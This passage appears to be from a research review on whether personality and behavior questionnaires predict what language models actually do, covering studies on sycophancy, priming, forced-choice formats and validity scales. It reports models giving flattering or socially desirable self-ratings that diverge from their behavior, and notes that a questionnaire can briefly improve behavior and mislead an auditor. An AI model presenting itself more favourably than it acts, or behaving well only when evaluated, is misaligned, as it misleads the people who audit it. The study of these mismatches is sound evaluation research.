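The models' advice was also much more uniform than people's choices. In situations where people were evenly divided, a model gave the same recommendation in more than 90% of its samples on average, and models from different providers agreed at least 83% of the time. If nearly all models recommend the same action, a questionnaire has little difference in behavior to predict, even if the self-ratings vary.

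*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) examines tests of sexism, racism and morality. According to a summary by Kocielnik and colleagues, the scores had a weak or even negative relation to what the models did in more realistic tasks. A negative relation would mislead someone choosing between models, because the model with less sexist answers would tend to behave in a more sexist way. The approved answer is especially obvious on these subjects, and a model could have learned to give it without any change in the associations that affect its other output.

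### Asking about one specific behavior

The best reply to these negative results comes from Kocielnik and colleagues, largely the same team that carried out the persona experiments. They argue that earlier researchers asked the wrong questions in unfavorable conditions. Broad traits predict single acts poorly even in people, so a questionnaire about a specific behavior should have a better chance of predicting it.

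The questions are based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory that treats intentions as the most direct cause of deliberate behavior. Intentions depend on a person's attitude to the behavior, the social pressure they perceive and how much control they think they have. A Big Five item might be about caution in general, but these items are about the specific task, such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

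Eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered these questions and did versions of the four tasks from the earlier study. Each questionnaire had two versions that described opposite approaches, such as using independent judgment and deferring when uncertain. The two versions and 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt gave about 54 observations for each model and task. Models did the task either in the same conversation, after the questionnaire, or in a new one.

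The first two columns below give the average correlation between self-ratings and behavior. The last two show how well each measure in one condition correlated with the same measure in the other:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of self-ratings | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
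| Card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation for honesty, sycophancy and the card game was .40, which is in the usual range for correlations between people's intentions and behavior. The best Big Five traits reached only .06 to .07 on the same tasks. Of 88 Big Five correlations, three were significant, where chance would produce about four, and only one of the three had the expected sign.

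The specific questionnaires predicted behavior better than the Big Five, but their scores also had more room to vary. They described opposite approaches, so a model would naturally agree more with one version than the other. The Big Five items never changed, and a model's agreeableness score barely moves when only the seed or temperature changes. Part of the Big Five's failure may therefore be due to scores that hardly varied. The researchers also had some freedom in choosing which part of the theory to emphasize. Their main table links honesty to attitude and the card game to perceived control, but an appendix swaps the two.

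The correlation of −.59 for bias means that models that scored higher on intention to avoid bias produced more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with theory, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. In people, however, stated and implicit attitudes usually correlate weakly and positively, at about .15 to .25.

The two versions of the questionnaire may explain why the negative correlation is so strong. The researchers adjusted the sign of the behavior score according to the approach each version described. Suppose a model always gives unbiased judgment a 5 and quick, intuitive judgment a 2, but always makes stereotyped associations. It rates the approach it doesn't follow above the one it does, so the correlation is strongly negative even though its ratings and behavior never change between runs. This is a real mismatch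 between what the model endorses and what it does, but it is a single contrast between two versions. Treating it as 54 independent observations would make it look much more certain than it is.

### How earlier answers affect later behavior

The drop for sycophancy, from .47 to −.07, suggests that the questionnaire had influenced the behavior. A model's next word depends on all the text in its prompt. If the prompt includes a statement about deferring to others and the model's answer agreeing with it, the model becomes more likely to defer. Psychologists call this kind of influence priming.

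Suppose a model adopts the user's view in 30% of dilemmas when the dilemmas start the conversation. If it first agrees with a questionnaire item saying that it intends to defer to the user, it adopts the user's view in 60%. If it first agrees that it intends to judge independently, it does so in 10%. If half the conversations start with each answer, the correlation between stated intention and behavior is about .52. If the researcher then presents the dilemmas in a new conversation, the model's questionnaire answers stay the same, but it adopts the user's view 30% of the time whichever answer it gave, and the correlation falls to zero.

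Kocielnik and colleagues observed something similar. Self-ratings of sycophancy were fairly stable between the two conditions (.59), but sycophantic behavior was not (−.02). In Qwen3 235B, sycophantic behavior in one condition correlated −.96 with behavior in the other. This model had the best result in the earlier Big Five study, and its average link between intentions and behavior fell from .72 to −.14 when the conversations were separate.

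Describing an approach to a model may be enough to prime the model to use it, whatever answer the model gives. Kocielnik and colleagues note that models tend to adopt an approach when asked to evaluate it. A researcher could separate the effect of the description from the effect of the answer by replacing the model's answer in the prompt with one it did not give. For example, a model might agree that it would defer, and the researcher could change that answer to disagreement. If the model then behaved more independently, the changed answer would be responsible. If its behavior stayed the same, the description would be the more likely cause.

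Priming can't explain links that remain in separate conversations, since the second conversation contains nothing from the first. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute these links to a common cause in what the model learned during training. Honesty is their best positive example, but they call it provisional because the two versions of its questionnaire concern different outcomes, accurate confidence and stable confidence. Averaged across tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link in separate conversations. Llama's rose from .38 to .66, so seeing its earlier answers may have weakened the link.

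Personas didn't restore the link between self-ratings and behavior in any model that had lost it. In separate conversations, they made self-ratings more stable in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but the correlation for sycophancy rose only to .09, and the correlation for honesty fell to .38.

A questionnaire can temporarily improve the behavior it asks about, which can mislead an auditor. A model that has just said it intends to judge independently may resist the user for the rest of that conversation, then give in to the next user. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend asking the questions and testing the behavior in separate conversations.

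### What else could explain the weak results

A correlation near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model's self-description is empty. The scores may hardly vary, the measure of behavior may be unreliable, or there may be too few models. People's scores may also predict the same behavior poorly. The studies differ in how well they deal with these problems:

| Test | Do self-ratings vary enough? | Is behavior measured reliably? | Number of models | Human comparison |
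|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, ordinary prompts | Probably not | Unclear | 12 | Expected direction only |
| Han and colleagues, personas | Yes | Unclear | 12 | Expected direction only |
| Song and colleagues | Unclear for the Big Five | Unclear | 8 | Same replies, size unclear |
| Contreras | Yes, except for deference | Partly | 25 | None on the same items |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, specific questions | Yes | Depends on the task | 11 | Earlier studies of intentions |
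| Kocielnik and colleagues, Big Five | Probably not | Depends on the task | 11 | Earlier studies of traits |

Narrow score ranges can explain much of the Big Five evidence. Suppose a model's behavior followed its scores from run to run with a correlation of .20, as in people. With 27 runs, an estimate would have the right sign about 84% of the time. If the narrow range shrank the correlation to .06, as in the earlier example of range restriction, the estimate would have the right sign about 62% of the time. Han and colleagues' rates of agreement were between 45% and 62% for each trait, so even a link as strong as the one in people could have been hard to detect.

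This objection doesn't apply to their persona experiment, because agreeableness scores changed a great deal while sycophancy hardly did. It doesn't apply to Contreras's study either, because the highest and lowest models were about two points apart on a five-point scale for four of his five factors. Only deference scores were near the bottom of the scale, with every model below 2.

Unreliable ratings explain some of Contreras's weak correlations, but not most of them. He estimated reliability by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings in half and comparing the halves. The estimates ranged from .31 for deference and verbosity to .62 for guardedness. Correcting for unreliability raises the average correlation from .09 to about .15, mostly because of verbosity. The correlation for guardedness becomes −.18, further from what a valid scale would show. The correction can't make up for a poor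 choice of situations, and twenty requests may give models too few chances to show how cautious or deferential they are.

The small number of models is a more serious limitation. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant, and Contreras estimates that he would need about 50 models to detect a true correlation of that size reliably. His intervals for single factors are wide. The one for responsiveness runs from −.21 to .46. The average across factors is more informative because its interval ends at .18, which rules out a moderate average correlation among these models. One of the five scales could still be useful.

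A fair comparison with humans depends on how much behavior each study samples. Contreras's average correlation of .09 would not be much of a failure if the study had used broad traits to predict single acts, where the usual ceiling is .20. But it asked about specific habits and averaged over many replies, which should make prediction easier. Vazire and Mehl did something similar with people and found an average correlation of .26 between self-ratings and recorded behavior. Contreras's interval excludes .26, although the behaviors are too different for a strict comparison.

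Kocielnik and colleagues report that models' average self-ratings correlate with their average behavior, and suggest that this could help people choose between models. Their study covered 11 models, so such a correlation would have to be about .60 to be statistically significant. Contreras tested the same kind of prediction with more than twice as many models and found little evidence for it except in the case of verbosity.

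Testing more models will help only up to a point, because models from the same family are not really independent. It is more practical to collect many more replies from each model, in separate conversations and across many kinds of request. This would measure behavior more reliably and make any real link with the self-ratings easier to detect using existing models.

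## Question formats meant to resist saturation

If rating scales make it easy to give flattering answers, a different kind of question might produce scores that separate models better and say more about their behavior. Researchers have tried four main alternatives on language models:

| Format | What the respondent does | Cause it targets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Compares statements that sound equally good | Socially desirable responding and acquiescence | Loses information about how high the traits are overall |
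| Scenario test | Chooses what to do in a described situation | Items that openly name a trait | One option can still look better than the others |
| Validity scales | Answers extra items that reveal distorted answering | None (they detect distortion but don't prevent it) | Needs suitable norms |
| Story-based test | Writes a story about a picture | Items that openly name a trait | Writing skill affects the score |

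Disguising the items, which weakened the structure of models' Big Five answers, has a similar aim but keeps the rating scale.

### Comparing statements that sound equally good

On a rating scale, a respondent can give the top rating to both "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully". A forced-choice format presents the two together and asks which is more accurate. The first statement measures agreeableness and the second conscientiousness, but they sound equally good, so a respondent who wants to look good has no obvious answer. The format also prevents respondents from agreeing with every statement.

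Some forced-choice questions ask only which statement matches the respondent best. Others ask for the best and worst matches or a full ranking, according to *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025). Okada and colleagues used a graded version, in which the respondent compares two statements on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate), with 4 meaning "about the same".

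The format works only if the paired statements are equally desirable. "Respect others" paired with "Get back at others" would have an obvious best answer. Okada and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each of the IPIP statements would be in an adult, from 1 to 9, and averaged 30 ratings from each model. Both statements in the earlier example scored 9.00. As a check, the researchers also had the two models rate 100 trait adjectives, and these ratings correlated at .95 with published human ratings. An optimization program then selected 30 pairs in which the statements measure different traits and differ by at most 0.18 points in desirability.

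Asking a model to choose between options may change little without this matching. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and chose one of three ways of managing the emotions they showed. In a second run, it instead rated each option from 1 to 5. Every significant association between a trait and a strategy kept its direction.

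### Why counting choices gives a fixed total

The simplest way to score forced choice is to give a point to the trait whose statement the respondent picks. With 30 pairs, every respondent has 30 points to divide among five traits, so nobody can score high on all of them. A very agreeable and fairly conscientious respondent would choose "Treat all people equally" over "Complete tasks successfully", but so would one who is only slightly agreeable and not at all conscientious. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning they compare a respondent's traits with each other and not with other people's.

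A fixed total also distorts the correlations between traits. Suppose the five scores have the same variance $s^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar r$. Their sum never varies, so

$$5s^2 + 20\bar r s^2 = 0, \qquad \bar r = -.25$$

The average correlation is −.25 whatever the respondents are like. Simple counting would therefore make the trait scores look distinct, even if the underlying traits still correlated at .92.

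Thurstonian item response models are meant to solve this problem. They treat each choice as evidence about two unobserved quantities, one for each statement, which represent how well the statements fit the respondent. In the version that Okada and colleagues use, a statement's fit is $\mu = a\theta$, where θ is the respondent's trait score and *a* expresses how strongly the statement reflects the trait (it is negative for a reverse-keyed item). The answer depends on the difference between the right and left statements:

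$$\eta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_L}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose a respondent scores 1.5 on agreeableness and 0.5 on conscientiousness, where 0 is average, and both statements have *a* = 1. If "Treat all people equally" is on the left, η is (0.5 − 1.5)/√2, or −0.71. The model uses a set of thresholds to convert η into probabilities for the seven answers. If the threshold for answering 5 or more is 0.5, the probability of doing so is $1/(1 + e^{1.21})$, or about 23%.

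Now suppose the respondent wants to look good, which adds 1 to the fit of both statements. The difference is still −1, so the answer doesn't change. On a rating scale, both ratings would go up.

A comparison can also measure how high the traits are overall, but only if agreeing with one statement indicates a high level of its trait and agreeing with the other indicates a low level of a different trait. Replacing "Complete tasks successfully" on the right with "Shirk my duties" changes η to (−0.5 − 1.5)/√2. η then depends on the sum of the two traits, so it separates a respondent who is high on both from one who is low on both. But the pairs that best measure the overall level are also the easiest to fake. "Shirk my duties" has a desirability rating of 1.03, so anyone trying to look good would reject it.

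### Telling nine models to make a good impression

Okada and colleagues tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 personas with preset Big Five scores. The persona prompts described all five traits with adjectives and intensity words such as "very" and "a bit". Each persona answered once after being told to be honest and once after being told to give "a really good impression". The personas rated 60 statements on a seven-point scale and compared the same statements in 30 matched pairs.

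The researchers estimated trait scores with item response models for both formats, then calculated how far each persona's score moved between the two instructions. The effect size for a trait is

$$d = \frac{\text{mean shift}}{\text{standard deviation of the shifts}}$$

with the sign reversed for neuroticism so that a positive value always means a move toward the desirable pole. If the scores rose by 0.6 on average and the shifts had a standard deviation of 0.4, *d* would be 1.5.

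Nine models and five traits give 45 comparisons for each format. On the rating scale, all 45 shifted toward the desirable end of the trait, by amounts comparable to those in people told to fake their answers. Under matched forced choice, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero, although some models kept a noticeable one. Averaged across traits, most models' effect sizes were above 0.5 on the rating scale and typically below 0.5 with forced choice. With 50 personas, an effect size has to reach about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment can't distinguish the smallest shifts from no shift.

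The effect size also depends on how noisy the scores are. If random error raised the standard deviation of the shifts from 0.4 to 0.8, *d* would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 without any change in the average shift. Thirty comparisons probably measure a trait less precisely than 60 ratings, so noise may account for part of the improvement. Noise can't account for most of it, because the average profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro under the two instructions were also much closer together with forced choice.

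However, under the honest instruction, forced-choice scores usually matched the intended profiles less closely than rating-scale scores did. Most models' average correlations still stayed at .50 or above. Okada and colleagues note that the comparison may be unfair to forced choice because that format collected half as many answers.

### What personas can and cannot show

Okada and colleagues used personas to provide known profiles to recover. Personas also leave room for scores to rise. A model that scores 6.8 out of 7 on agreeableness without a persona can gain at most 0.2 points when told to make a good impression, so a researcher might conclude that it resists faking. With a persona that starts at 4, the score can rise by 3 points.

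Because the models answered as personas, the experiment tests the format and provides little evidence about a model's default answers. A model answering as itself has no description to follow, as an honest persona does. The difference between scores under the two instructions also leaves out any flattery already present under the honest one. If an accurate score would be 3.5, and the model gives 4.5 when told to be honest and 4.8 when told to impress, the measured shift is only 0.3 points, although the honest answer was already a full point too high. The result shows that matched pairs largely keep requested exaggeration out of the scores, but not how much models exaggerate without being asked.

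### The overall level that matched pairs miss

The format achieves its result by using 30 pairs in which both statements point toward the desirable pole of their traits or both point away from it. Twelve pairs combine an ordinary item with a reverse-keyed one, but all twelve involve neuroticism, where the low end is the desirable one. For example, "Respect others" appears with "Remain calm under pressure".

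If every statement reflected its trait equally strongly, a respondent could become one point more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable and one point less neurotic without changing any of the 30 differences, so the questionnaire would not detect the shift. Real statements differ in strength, so some information about the overall level survives, but probably not much. These pairs are therefore worst at detecting a uniformly flattering shift, which is roughly what the instruction to impress produced on the rating scale.

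The check against the intended profiles doesn't rule this out. Okada and colleagues generated the personas with correlations found in people, in whom desirable traits tend to go together. The average correlation between traits, with neuroticism reversed, was .31. Suppose a test measured each persona's traits perfectly relative to that persona's own average but revealed nothing about the average. Its scores would still correlate with the intended ones at

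$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{1 + 4(.31)}{5}} \approx .74$$

That is above the .70 the researchers count as strong recovery. They could test the overall level directly by averaging each persona's five estimated scores, with neuroticism reversed, and correlating the result with the intended average.

Matched forced choice keeps flattery out of the scores largely by not measuring the dimension on which flattery occurs. It can still help show whether a model presents itself as more conscientious than agreeable. It is poorly suited to showing whether one model is kinder, calmer and more diligent than another, because it would remove a real difference of that kind along with the flattery.

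### Ranking three statements without personas

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, tested forced choice on models answering as themselves. They had six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate the desirability of 120 IPIP statements from 1 to 10, then grouped the statements into blocks of three whose ratings were within two points of each other. The same models ranked the statements in each block by how well each described their "nature as an AI". The first choice earned 1 point, the second 0 and the third −1, with the signs reversed for reverse-keyed items.

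Both formats produced high scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness and low scores for neuroticism and extraversion. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were nearly equal on the rating scale, but conscientiousness was clearly higher in most models' rankings. Extraversion also fell much further in the rankings.

Li and colleagues suggest that social desirability had inflated extraversion on the rating scale. But extraversion could also be low because of the scoring, if conscientiousness is high. When all three statements in a block are ordinary items, their points add up to 0, so any points that conscientiousness gains must come from other traits. The statements are also matched much less closely than Okada and colleagues' pairs, and a gap of two points may leave one answer obviously better.

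The paper concludes that forced choice better captures differences between models. But its example suggests the opposite, since GPT-3.5's profile stood out on the rating scale and looked more like the others' in the rankings. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that rankings separate the traits within a model.

Li and colleagues also report that the rankings were more consistent than the ratings in five of the six models, with GPT-4o scoring .923 for rankings and .733 for ratings. But the rating index compares ordinary items with reversed ones, while the ranking index measures how often two statements keep the same order when the researchers rearrange the block. For each pair, the ranking index counts whichever order is more common across six presentations, so it can't fall below .50, and a model that ranked at random would average about .66. Llama 3.1 8B's ranking score of .824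 is therefore less impressive than it looks, although it is well above chance.

### Choosing a course of action

Scenario tests replace statements about the respondent with situations. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called TRAIT, built from 71 items in two human questionnaires on the Big Five and the dark traits. GPT-4 expanded the items into 1,600 descriptions and then 8,000 situations, each with four possible responses. In one, a user who walks to clear their head finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful. The options include walking alone and inviting another friend.

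Two options for each question suggest a high level of the trait and two suggest a low level. Two psychology professionals correctly identified the intended level for 97.5% of a sample of options. The score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much probability the model gives to the high-level options, averaged over two option orders.

The table compares TRAIT's Big Five questions with the 44-item Big Five Inventory, averaged over eight mostly small models:

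| Measure | Big Five Inventory | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals when answering freely | 53.9% | 3.1% |
| Refusals with multiple choice | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| Answers that changed with a different prompt | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Answers that changed with the order of options | 62.0% | 33.5% |
| Answers that changed with a paraphrase | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Scores that moved as instructed by a high- or low-trait prompt | 45.0% | 77.5% |

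The clearest improvement with TRAIT is that models refuse less often, presumably because they can give advice without claiming a personality. TRAIT was no more robust to paraphrasing. Its answers changed less when the options were reordered, but this may be partly due to the format, since a rating scale has more neighboring answers for a model to shift between.

Scores on several traits still lean toward the desirable pole. GPT-4 scored 93 on conscientiousness, 86 on agreeableness and 0 on psychopathy, and Claude Sonnet scored 91, 87 and 0. Openness and extraversion are exceptions. GPT-4 scored 58 on openness and 35 on extraversion, and the tuned models scored lower on both traits than the pretrained ones. This profile is more consistent with giving careful advice than with claiming every virtue. "Stay home and rest", for example, may be sensible advice even though it counts as introverted.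 The format seems to remove the incentive to endorse every flattering adjective, but models still have an incentive to choose the responsible option.

Lee and colleagues also compared models at successive training stages, which could help explain where flattering answers come from. They tested Llama-2-7B, a version trained on example replies, and a version with preference optimization added. In this family, almost all of the change came with the training on example replies, after which agreeableness rose by 22.9 points and psychopathy fell by 49.8. After preference optimization, agreeableness rose by another 0.6 points and psychopathy fell by another 1.4.

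The large change in scores after the first step may partly come from the model understanding the questions better. In the main comparison, Llama-2-7B scored between 42 and 48 on the three dark traits, close to the 50 that random choices would give. But for seven of the eight traits, scores moved in the direction that the training data favored, according to a classifier that counted high-trait and low-trait examples. The preference data had almost equal numbers of each, which would explain why the second step changed scores so little. Other preference data could have a larger effect.

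### Scales that check the other answers

Some human questionnaires include validity scales, which are meant to detect signs that the other answers are unreliable. The MMPI, the clinical inventory that Vasiliuk and colleagues gave to language models, has several. One flags respondents who give the same answer, "true" or "false", almost regardless of content, and another flags inconsistent answers to related items. The Lie scale flags denials of minor faults that most people would admit to, and the Defensiveness scale flags subtler attempts to appear well adjusted.

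The first two work for models much as they do for people. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" to 96% of the statements, and the researchers excluded it. Models that exceeded the usual human cutoff for inconsistency also gave untrustworthy results on the rest of the test. These checks catch a model that isn't responding to the items, a problem that a moderate average score would hide.

The scales for flattering answers are harder to interpret. The table shows standardized scores for five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models playing ordinary characters:

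| Model | Lie: base | Lie: tuned | Defensiveness: base | Defensiveness: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 54 | 39 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 46 | 62 | 46 | 62 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 51 | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66 | 59 | 62 | 58 |
| Gemma 7B | 51 | 42 | 47 | 42 |

Both scores rose after tuning in three pairs and fell in two, so tuning doesn't always make a model's characters more defensive on this test. The larger difficulty is the meaning of 50. A standardized score is

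$$T = 50 + 10 \times \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *x* is the raw score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a comparison group. Vasiliuk and colleagues used the answers of 41 language models as that group because models' raw averages differ so much from people's. Suppose models deny 9 minor faults on average and people deny 4, with a standard deviation of 2 (invented figures). A model that denies 9 gets a score of 50 against other models but 75 against people. Model norms can identify an unusually defensive model, but they can't reveal defensiveness that all models share, which is the kind that would saturate scores.

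Human norms wouldn't entirely solve the problem. A chatbot can accurately deny some faults that are nearly universal in people, such as putting off chores. A researcher who subtracted the Lie score from the other scores might then remove an accurate description along with the flattery.

### Stories about pictures

Story-based tests avoid direct questions. In the Thematic Apperception Test, which dates from the 1930s, a person sees ambiguous pictures and makes up a story about each. Psychologists who use it assume that the stories reflect the teller's feelings and conflicts. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that accept images, using seven of the pictures. Each model wrote 63 stories, three for every combination of picture and instruction wording.

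Four models then rated the stories from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, with higher scores for more mature psychological functioning. On 90 stories that human experts had already rated, their ratings correlated with the experts' at .60 to .68. The 15 models' stories scored highest for understanding why people act as they do, complex characters and a coherent sense of self, averaging 6.23 to 6.36. They scored lowest for self-esteem, concern with moral standards and handling aggression, averaging 4.92 to 5.54.

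On this test, avoiding unpleasant material can lower a score, because a story that handles aggression well has to acknowledge it. Dzega and colleagues suggest that alignment training may discourage hostile content, but say they can't separate this effect from an inability to portray such conflicts. The test therefore doesn't show whether flattery has decreased or only changed form.

The totals also approach the maximum, with GPT-5 averaging 6.7 out of 7. Larger and newer models generally scored higher than older and smaller ones. Better writing is a plausible explanation, since in people the ratings for complexity and causal understanding correlate with measures of intelligence. GPT-5 was also one of the four raters, so it helped grade its own stories. Stories are also weaker evidence about a model than about a person, because a model can write equally well about a calm character or a violent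 one when asked.

### Whether a better format predicts behavior

None of these experiments tested whether an alternative format predicts models' behavior in ordinary conversations better than a rating scale does. Okada and colleagues compared scores with persona descriptions. Lee and colleagues left open-ended replies and longer conversations for later work, and Dzega and colleagues did not test the story scores against behavior. *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024) reports that in people, graded forced choice produces slightly higher agreement between self-descriptions and other people's descriptions than rating scales do, but this is not evidence about models.

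In the MMPI study, Defensiveness correlated with the length of models' answers at .74 on one set of reasoning questions and .81 on another. The reported *p*-values imply about 11 models, and the test has many scales, so a correlation this strong could have appeared by chance. Instruction tuning might also explain it, since tuned models tend to explain their answers and often score higher on Defensiveness. Within the Mistral family, higher Defensiveness also went with lower scores on TruthfulQA (−.89), but related models provide little independent evidence.

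There is reason for caution about scenario tests, because when Contreras gave models both statements and scenarios about the same five qualities, the two sets of scores were essentially unrelated. This could mean that scenarios measure something closer to behavior, or that neither format measures the qualities well.

A direct comparison would give the same models both formats and measure the same behavior in separate conversations. Suppose rating-scale scores correlated with behavior at .10 and scenario scores at .30, a worthwhile improvement. If the two sets of scores correlated with each other at .50, the study would need roughly 180 models for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. For forced choice, a better test is whether a model's answers rank the traits in the same order as its replies in conversation do, since forced-choice scores contain little information about the traits'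 overall level.

It may be easier to stop asking the model about itself. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, had other AI agents rate a model's personality and found that their ratings matched human judgments more closely than the model's self-ratings did. Averaging ratings across observers improved reliability, up to about five to seven observers. AI observers can share biases with the model they rate, as the responsiveness ratings in Contreras's study suggest, so human ratings of real conversations are still needed as a check.
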